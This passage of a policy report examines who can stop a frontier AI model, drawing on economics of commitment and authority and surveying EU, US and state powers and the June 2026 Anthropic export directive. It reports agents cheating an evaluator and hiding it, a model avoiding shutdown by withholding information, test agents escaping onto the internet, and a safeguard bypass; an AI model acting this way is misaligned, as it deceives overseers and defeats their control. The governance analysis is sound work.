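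How much a company loses by pausing also depends on what its rivals do. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a company that pauses alone could fall years behind and lose its lead without making anyone safer. Industry proposals to slow down together are meant both to reduce that loss and to make a pause improve safety.

The rule is crude because it leaves out whatever the holder would learn during the pause, which might be the main reason to pause. It is also little help with a trust or a regulator that owns no shares in the firm, because both the loss and the cost then depend on what the holder's members care about and who can reward or punish them.

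### The commitment problem

Kydland and Prescott (1977) explain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why a holder can take every loss to society into account and still be unable to make a believable threat. They call a policy consistent if the policymaker makes the best available choice at each date, given what people have already done and that later choices will follow the same principle. They show that such a policy generally leads to a worse result than a plan fixed in advance.

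One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is worth building dams to protect them. A government may announce that it will never build the dams. People can see that it will change its mind once they have moved in, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

Let x₁ be what people do in the first period and π₂ the policy in the second. By the time the policymaker chooses π₂, x₁ is already fixed, so the policymaker weighs only the policy's later effects. Finding the best plan requires adding one more term, which is the effect of π₂ on x₁ (because people anticipate the policy) multiplied by the value of changing x₁. The consistent policy is optimal only if that term is zero. Even a policymaker who considers the whole future has no reason to count this term when choosing π₂, because people have already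 made their first-period decisions.

The same thing can happen with a frontier model. Suppose rivals are carrying on, so a pause would cost $20 billion and bring society $10 billion. Thorough testing during development would remove the same amount of risk and cost the developer only $5 billion. The holder announces that it will stop any model that has not gone through the tests. A developer that believes this will test, because testing is cheaper than a pause. The holder then never has to act, and society is $5 billion better off.

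But suppose the developer skips the tests and finishes the model. The holder now compares $10 billion with $20 billion and lets the model run. The developer can predict this, so it doesn't test.

A government can solve the flood-plain problem by prohibiting the houses. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the similar example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount set in calm conditions. Residual decisions are harder because, by definition, nobody has set a threshold for them. But people can still settle the default in advance, as OpenAI does with its rule that staff should pause within 30 minutes unless they can show that an alarm is false. A holder could apply a similar default to evidence that no alarm was designed to catch, though someone would still have to decide which evidence was alarming enough to trigger it.

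Another remedy is to choose a decision-maker with different preferences. It comes from the study of inflation, which is Kydland and Prescott's main example. In their model, unemployment equals its natural rate plus a positive constant, λ, times the difference between expected and actual inflation. Suppose λ is one half, the natural rate is 5 percent and people expect no inflation. By producing inflation of 4 percent, the government can cut unemployment to 3 percent. Once people expect 4 percent, unemployment goes back to 5 percent, so the country has more inflation and no more jobs than it started with. Returning to zero inflation while they still expect 4 percent would push unemployment up to 7 percent.

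Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People believe such a banker's promise of low inflation because the banker wants to keep it. Rogoff advised against choosing someone who cares only about inflation, because that person would do too little to protect employment after an economic shock.

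In the testing example, a holder that weighted harm from a disaster more than twice as heavily as society does would value the pause at over $20 billion. It would carry out the threat, so the developer would test. But this holder would also pause a thoroughly tested model over a newly discovered risk when the pause was worth only $10 billion to society. The holder should therefore be only somewhat more cautious than the public. This is a reasonable argument for appointing cautious people to a board or a trust, though their caution will sometimes be a mistake from the public's point of view.

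A holder's record is harder to judge than a central banker's. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so people can find out within a few years whether a banker is as strict as promised. But if a holder pauses a model and nothing bad happens, people can't tell whether the pause prevented a disaster or wasted $20 billion.

A holder that never pauses a model will usually look right. If it lets ten models run, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them will. Outcomes therefore do little to distinguish a strict holder from one that would never act, so a holder has to earn its reputation through its conduct, including whether it has used or rehearsed its power and what evidence it relied on.

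A strict decision-maker also helps only while in office. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration can immediately alter people's expectations. A developer that expects a more lenient holder next year might just wait.

### Formal and real authority

A holder that wants to stop a model can do little with that right unless it knows when to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the board may follow the chief executive.

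In their model, a principal and an agent both try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The principal, who holds the formal right to decide, learns this with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. If the principal learns it, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent learns it, she accepts his proposal, because she would probably do worse by guessing. The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E) × e.

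Suppose a holder has a 20 percent chance of understanding a model well enough to judge for itself, and the developer has a 90 percent chance. The holder makes the real decision 20 percent of the time, the developer makes it 72 percent, and in the remaining 8 percent neither knows enough to propose anything. The developer has most of the real authority, although it has no legal authority. Aghion and Tirole add that agents gain real authority when the principal is overloaded, when the decision is urgent, or when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene.

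A holder might try to escape this by refusing permission until the developer proves its case. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would harm the principal and the agent can prove which ones, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until he has ruled the harmful ones out. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, so the holder needs less expertise. But it works only with what they call hard information, which the other party can check. Cotra observes that AI companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A holder that insisted on hard proof today might have to refuse almost everything or settle for the developer's opinion.

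Requiring approval before launch also makes a holder's threat more believable. Aghion and Tirole compare prior approval with an arrangement in which the agent may start without permission and the principal can stop the project later at a cost. A principal who has to wait overrules the agent only if the stakes are high. If stopping a model after launch cost $20 billion, a holder would do so for a benefit of $50 billion but not for one of $10 billion. If refusing before launch cost only $5 billion, the holder would refuse in both cases. However, prior approval gives developers less reason to start ambitious projects.

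Their most awkward result for supporters of an outside holder is that an agent whom the principal can overrule may prefer to keep her uninformed. An agent whom nobody can overrule always benefits if the principal knows more, because she can help when he is stuck. If she can overrule him, he gains from informing her only if β, the fraction of his best outcome that he can expect when she chooses, is greater than e, his chance of working out his own preferred course. For example, a developer that would keep 30 percent of its benefit under the holder's preferred decision, and has a 90 percent chance of working out its own preferred course, does better by saying nothing.

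A safety institute with no power to stop a model might therefore learn more from developers than one with that power. This is a drawback of giving an institute the power, but the argument assumes that disclosure is voluntary and that the institute and developers want quite different things. A legal duty to disclose, backed by inspections, would weaken the effect.

Inspections also have limits. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent has to discover what is worth doing, and closer monitoring discourages him from looking. They contrast this with cases in which everyone knows beforehand what misconduct looks like, such as a manager embezzling money, where closer monitoring improves behaviour. If this carries over to AI, inspecting a developer for known violations should help, but closely supervising open-ended safety research might make the developer less keen to look for problems that the holder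 could use against it.

### When the model is also a strategic party

The developer may itself depend on a subordinate, the AI system, that withholds information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Aghion and Tirole's model to an AI system that acts strategically to protect its goals, for example by avoiding shutdown. They called this application speculative in 2018, but it is less speculative now because, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's 2026 tests cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

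Earlier models of human control generally assumed that an AI system would use people's past behavior to predict whether they would interrupt it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the system's beliefs about what people know should matter too. A system could leave its off switch intact and still avoid shutdown by not sharing information that would lead someone to use the switch. Testing whether anyone controls the system therefore takes more than checking that the switch works.

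In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can encourage an agent to learn more by staying uninformed, because this credibly commits the principal not to interfere. That might suit a company that wants its AI system to explore freely, but it would undermine a holder's threat to stop a model, since the developer and the model would both know that the holder could not tell when to act.

Frequent requests for human guidance might be a sign that a system is well aligned, since a badly aligned system has more to lose by deferring to people. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system could learn to ask only when little is at stake and to carry on without asking when people might say no.

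### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recently had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its work shows how much an outsider can learn when a developer cooperates, and how much of that the developer can stop it from sharing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. From August 12 to October 29, METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

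Faster AI research leaves anyone with the right to stop a model less time to investigate it before the next one arrives. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3, and it attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

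The arrangement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and the redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but could not show readers that material.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If faster AI research is itself a danger, publishing instructions for it would make little sense as a safety measure. But the company under assessment decided what counted as an instruction. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

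An earlier document shows how much private information can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

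METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside holder with only the public wording would have had much less reason to investigate that possibility.

A British parliamentary committee has since tried to get the missing evidence. In a letter of December 4 titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf to supply the unredacted report, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a good reason for keeping something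 from competitors does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

That seems right, and it applies even more to a body that might have to stop a model. Such a holder needs to see developers' secrets itself, under a right that the developer cannot withdraw partway through, but it does not need developers to publish them.

### Six tests for any holder

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to make a difference, with accountability for failing to do so. Combined with the economics, this definition suggests six tests that apply equally to a ministry, a company board or a trust.

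| Test | What to find out | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Can it order a pause, retraining or shutdown, or only recommend one? | A power in law or in the company's constitution that names who may use it |
| Information | Can it learn of a danger without relying on the developer's goodwill? | Access that the developer cannot cut off, and staff who can interpret what they see |
| Ability to carry out the order | Will the computers actually stop, and does anyone know where all the copies are? | A successful drill with independent observers |
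| Willingness to bear the cost | Would it still want to act once the losses were certain and the benefit was only probable? | Past decisions that cost it something, or members whose pay and careers do not depend on the developer |
| Speed | Can it decide before most of the harm has happened? | Measured times from alarm to decision and from decision to halt |
| Survival of the power after use | Who could remove or weaken it after an unpopular decision? | Protection against dismissal, or a record of earlier use without reprisal |

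A holder that fails one of these tests badly may pose no threat, however well it does on the others. But strength on one test can partly make up for weakness on another. For example, a body whose approval a developer needs before launch doesn't need to act as quickly as one that has to interrupt a running model.

The pause rule can account for the value lost to delay. Suppose an immediate pause is worth $50 billion, and the harm it would prevent builds up evenly over ten days. A holder that needs six days to act can prevent only 40 percent of that harm. The pause is then worth $20 billion, which no longer exceeds its cost.

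Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a right to stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. They would rather read an honest admission that a body has never stopped anything than a description of its procedures. They also warn against judging a holder by the number of stops it has ordered. The number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more revealing, because developers who take a holder seriously will often change their decisions without being ordered to.

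The sixth test affects the holder's behaviour long before anyone tries to take its right away. Suppose a holder expects to lose its right if it ever uses it, and values keeping the right for later at $40 billion. If a pause now would cost the holder $60 billion, including that $40 billion, it will not order one even when the pause is worth $50 billion to society. The holder may sincerely intend to stop a more dangerous model, but a developer that understands this can run any model that is not dangerous enough to make the holder act.

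## Who can legally stop a frontier model today?

As of early December 2026, only the developer can legally stop a frontier model in most cases. No American law written for AI lets a public body halt a running model, though proposals in Congress would change that. The European Commission can take a model off the European market but has no power over copies running elsewhere.

### The default

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required this decision, and argues that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely. The second claim looked too strong by June, when the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two later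 Anthropic models. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, and no law gave any official the job of deciding whether the models were safe to run.

Independent evaluators have even less power. At most laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

The table shows which stages of a model's life each outside power reaches. The last row is a bill and not yet law.

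| Outside power | Training and internal tests | Release | Running copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Disputed | Yes, within the EU | Only by withdrawal or recall from the EU market |
| US export controls | Access by staff who are foreign nationals | Access by foreign nationals | Access by foreign nationals |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Voluntary early access only | No |
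| White House accord of September 2026 | No | No | No |
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois on frontier models | No | No | No |
| Courts | If a claimant wins an order | If a claimant wins an order | If a claimant wins an order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No express power | No approval needed | Yes, after a qualifying incident |

### The European Commission

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers.

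The Commission's strongest power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. As Perez explains, the request is really an order, because a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to prove any fixed level of risk.

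A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover may well be large enough to make a developer obey the Commission, because the Commission can close off only the European market, which would cost the developer much less than a complete pause. In the earlier example, a complete pause cost the developer $20 billion. The fine would match that only for a company with an annual turnover of about $667 billion.

A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The alert may lead to an evaluation, but the panel itself cannot compel access to a model or issue orders.

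The "stop button" in the AI Act is a separate requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must build in a way to interrupt these systems, and an organisation using one must suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. Both duties fall on private parties, and no public authority may use the button. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company judges for itself whether the risks are unacceptable.

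The Commission's authority over internal testing is uncertain. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

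The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the incidents happened. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore dispute whether it applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The lawyers' objection seems strongest for OpenAI, whose agents included a prototype it never meant to release. If the exemption does cover such testing, the Commission can act only once a developer puts a model on the market, and a model can do serious harm before then.

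### Federal policy in the United States

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, directs officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The relevant section expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

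That disclaimer prevents officials from turning the framework into a licensing scheme but leaves their other powers intact, so the export-control directive that followed a week later did not formally contradict it. The order makes five senior officials responsible for parts of AI security but puts none of them in charge overall. According to Perez, none of the five was involved in the directive.

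The White House accord of September 29, signed by President Trump and executives of six companies, is voluntary too, although Trump called it "morally binding". It recommends internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

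Perez found nothing in the accord about halting a system. An auditor who discovered a serious fault could presumably tell the board committee, but the company would still decide what to do.

### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. California gives developers 15 days to report, and New York gives them 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

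Reports under California's law go to the state's emergency services office, and those under New York's law go to an office within the state's financial regulator. Neither law specifies what these offices should do with a report, gives them power to intervene, or ensures that they have staff who can assess what they receive. A developer can meet its reporting duty and keep running the model.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits and reports could make another body's power to stop a model more useful by giving it more information about the models, but they are not much of a substitute for that power.

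The closest thing to a binding stop in American AI law is a labelling rule in California's AI Transparency Act. A developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has modified a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, though the system keeps running for everyone else.

### Courts and older powers

A court can in principle halt a model at any stage, including training, but only if someone brings a case and wins. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings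 that the technology could threaten humanity.

The claimants will have difficulty with proof. To get a preliminary injunction from a federal court, they must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss falls far short of that standard, even though the expected loss can justify a pause. State courts have their own tests, but a judge in either system may hesitate to halt an industry over a disaster that might never happen.

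Courts can also block a government's order to stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A district court blocked the order, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later reversed a ruling that the department was in contempt of court. A regulator that paused every frontier model because one had misbehaved would invite the same objection.

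Regulators can use some older powers to order the strictest form of shutdown, the deletion of a model's weights. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models built from face data it had used without proper consent. But outsiders can't readily tell whether a company has kept a copy, so the order relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied.

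### How rare stopping powers are

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. Three of the seven provide a way to halt a running system, and only one provision, Article 93 of the AI Act, applies to the underlying general-purpose model.

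On paper, some Asian laws give governments more power to stop an AI model than any law in the United States does. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient of the order has good cause to refuse. Vietnamese agencies can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it.

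None of the AI laws in force covers the servers that run a deployed system, their specialised chips or their power supply. If a developer refused to cooperate, an official trying to stop its model would therefore have no AI law to use against the data centre.

### What happened in past incidents

Perez also examined how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under the same written rules, and Perez settled disagreements by a procedure fixed beforehand. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

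In 972 cases, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. Of the 241 systems that were stopped, companies stopped 76 by their own decision, government orders stopped 58 and court orders stopped 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34, and built-in technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or the technology did not exist. For example, no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, although the courts could have stopped using it. The technology was missing when a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping centre, because the robot could not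 detect the hazard in time.

| Type of incident | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 632 | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| System did not act autonomously | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System acted autonomously over several steps | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| Physical harm, at any level of autonomy | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The overall figure suggests that lawmakers mainly need to grant more authority, but the fourth row, the most relevant to frontier models working as agents, suggests the opposite. That row contains only 35 incidents, most involving vehicles and robots, and Perez added this breakdown after the original plan.

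The 80 percent legal share also depends heavily on Perez's advance decision to count harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. This rule appears in both models' reasoning for 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall to 41 percent and the main finding would reverse.

The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable, though the database probably overstates it because people are less likely to report a system that someone quietly stopped in time. The two models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The data end in May 2026, before that summer's escapes from testing, so they provide little evidence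 about the most capable models.

### Proposals in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would address both gaps. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. It would require large developers to maintain the technical means to stop their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use those means. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

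The Secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents are unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, and loss-of-control scenarios. The last category includes any case of a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition could cover a fairly trivial fault, which would give the Secretary something close to a residual right.

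However, the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out onto the internet, but the company could reasonably dispute that. The bill may also not cover models that a developer keeps for its own use, because it applies to companies that make the technology available to others.

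A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, well below the $20 billion cost of the pause in the earlier example. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law, which is probably the more serious threat. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first.

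Anthropic has circulated a different proposal, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough."

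The two proposals put the burden of delay on different parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would stop the model first and leave the company to argue its case while losing money. Anthropic's draft would let the model keep running while the government tried to prove its case, largely with evidence held by the developer. Requiring a court's approval sensibly protects against officials who want to stop a model for reasons other than safety, but the government may be unable to prove that a catastrophe is imminent until very late.

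Just Security favours a power to pause models before release. A regulator would test a finished model and could keep it off the market if its capabilities exceeded a threshold set in advance. Developers could still train and refine models, so this power would not address accidents during development. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was the only American proposal Perez examined that would have required developers to be able to halt a training run.

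### Who decides when a model may restart?

None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey establishes who may let a stopped system resume, or on what evidence. A law that gives someone the power to stop a model but does not mention restarting it therefore creates a new residual decision about whether to restart. That decision can matter as much as the decision to stop. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again a day after the company restarted its tests in July 2026.

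The order's terms determine who decides by default whether the model restarts. If the order has no end date, the official who issued it can keep the model off by doing nothing. If the order only requires the developer to correct a violation, the developer can restart the model as soon as it believes it has complied.

An official with an open-ended veto over restarting a model has a strong bargaining position. Suppose the model earns its developer $50 million a day. The official could demand concessions unrelated to safety, and the developer would lose $50 million for every day it refused. In the property-rights models, a developer that expected this would invest less from the start. Letting the developer decide when to restart avoids that problem, but the stop may then last only until the developer persuades itself that the danger has passed.

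Aviation regulators let a grounded aircraft fly again once it has been repaired. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before investigators had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return, and when it lifted the ban in November 2020, it specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. An AI regulator would find this harder, because an inspector can confirm that an airline has installed new software but cannot so easily confirm that retraining has removed a dangerous tendency from a model.

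The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer under an order to preserve the weights, which keeps a restart possible, but it sets no time limit and no conditions for resuming. Perez proposes that emergency orders state the conditions for a restart and who may certify that the developer has met them. The orders would also expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. With a 14-day limit, the official in the example could impose losses of at most $700 million before having to justify the order again.

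Letting an order expire is also risky, because the developer may hold the evidence needed to renew it. The developer could then wait out the 14 days and restart a model that was still dangerous. A time limit therefore works best if the developer must share what it learns while the model is off, and if the 14-day count pauses whenever it fails to share.

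## How would a government use the power?

A government that can stop a private developer's model is in a very different position from one that owns the developer and would have to stop its own model. In June 2026 the US government forced a private developer to withdraw two models within a day. No American frontier developer is state-owned, so evidence on how a government would stop its own model has to come from economic theory and the history of nuclear power and spaceflight.

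### The June 2026 directive

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

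Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies also called officials.

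The two sides disagree about what happened next. Officials say they spent hours on June 12 asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, according to Fortune (2026). A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not meet the deadline. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

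Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not order Anthropic to switch off either model, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

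Lutnick said he acted because he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop almost every new release in the industry, because no developer's safeguards are perfect. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a clear and fair process set by statute.

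Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could produce such code too.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. The classifier blocks it more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with its tests and a significant amount of computing power.

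### Fast and compulsory, but poorly explained

The directive showed that the US government can quickly make a developer stop. The withdrawal came little more than a day after Jassy's call. Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, obeyed the same evening even though it thought the order was wrong.

The government's legal right to act was less certain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use AI models remotely and export rules do not cover remote access. Anthropic complied, so no court settled the question. A threat can evidently work without a firm legal basis if defying it would be too risky for the company.

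The government gave little justification for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests models. But according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

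Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what standard the department had applied. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume. A developer would need these answers to avoid a similar order.

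Most of the evidence that the order was a mistake comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest, and from security experts who took its side. More than 80 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government may have had better evidence that it could not publish. Even so, a threat to stop a model improves safety in advance only if developers can tell what would trigger it. Other companies most likely learned to stay on good terms with the White House, which would not necessarily make their models safer.

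### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

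OpenAI agreed to the request. It began a limited preview on June 26 and released the model broadly on July 9. It objected, however, to making such a process the long-term default. The request caused much less disruption than the Anthropic directive had, because nobody depended on GPT-5.6 yet.

The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), pointing out that the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Kessler's testimony supports that view. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not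 follow the voluntary route.

A formal licensing law normally specifies which models need a licence, what standard they must meet and how companies can appeal. The American arrangement does none of this, so the White House is right that it is not a licensing system in law. But a developer with a model as capable as Mythos would be taking a large risk by releasing it without first consulting the government, which in practice amounts to a licence requirement without the usual protections. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August, but had still not published it when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in October.

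Just Security had predicted that the courts would quickly block any compulsory permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute, but they can do so only if a company sues. At the $50 million a day assumed earlier, the 13 days between the preview of GPT-5.6 and its broad release would have cost $650 million. A lawsuit could easily have lasted longer and damaged relations with the government before the next release, so a company may reasonably comply with a request that it could defeat in court.

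### The Pentagon dispute

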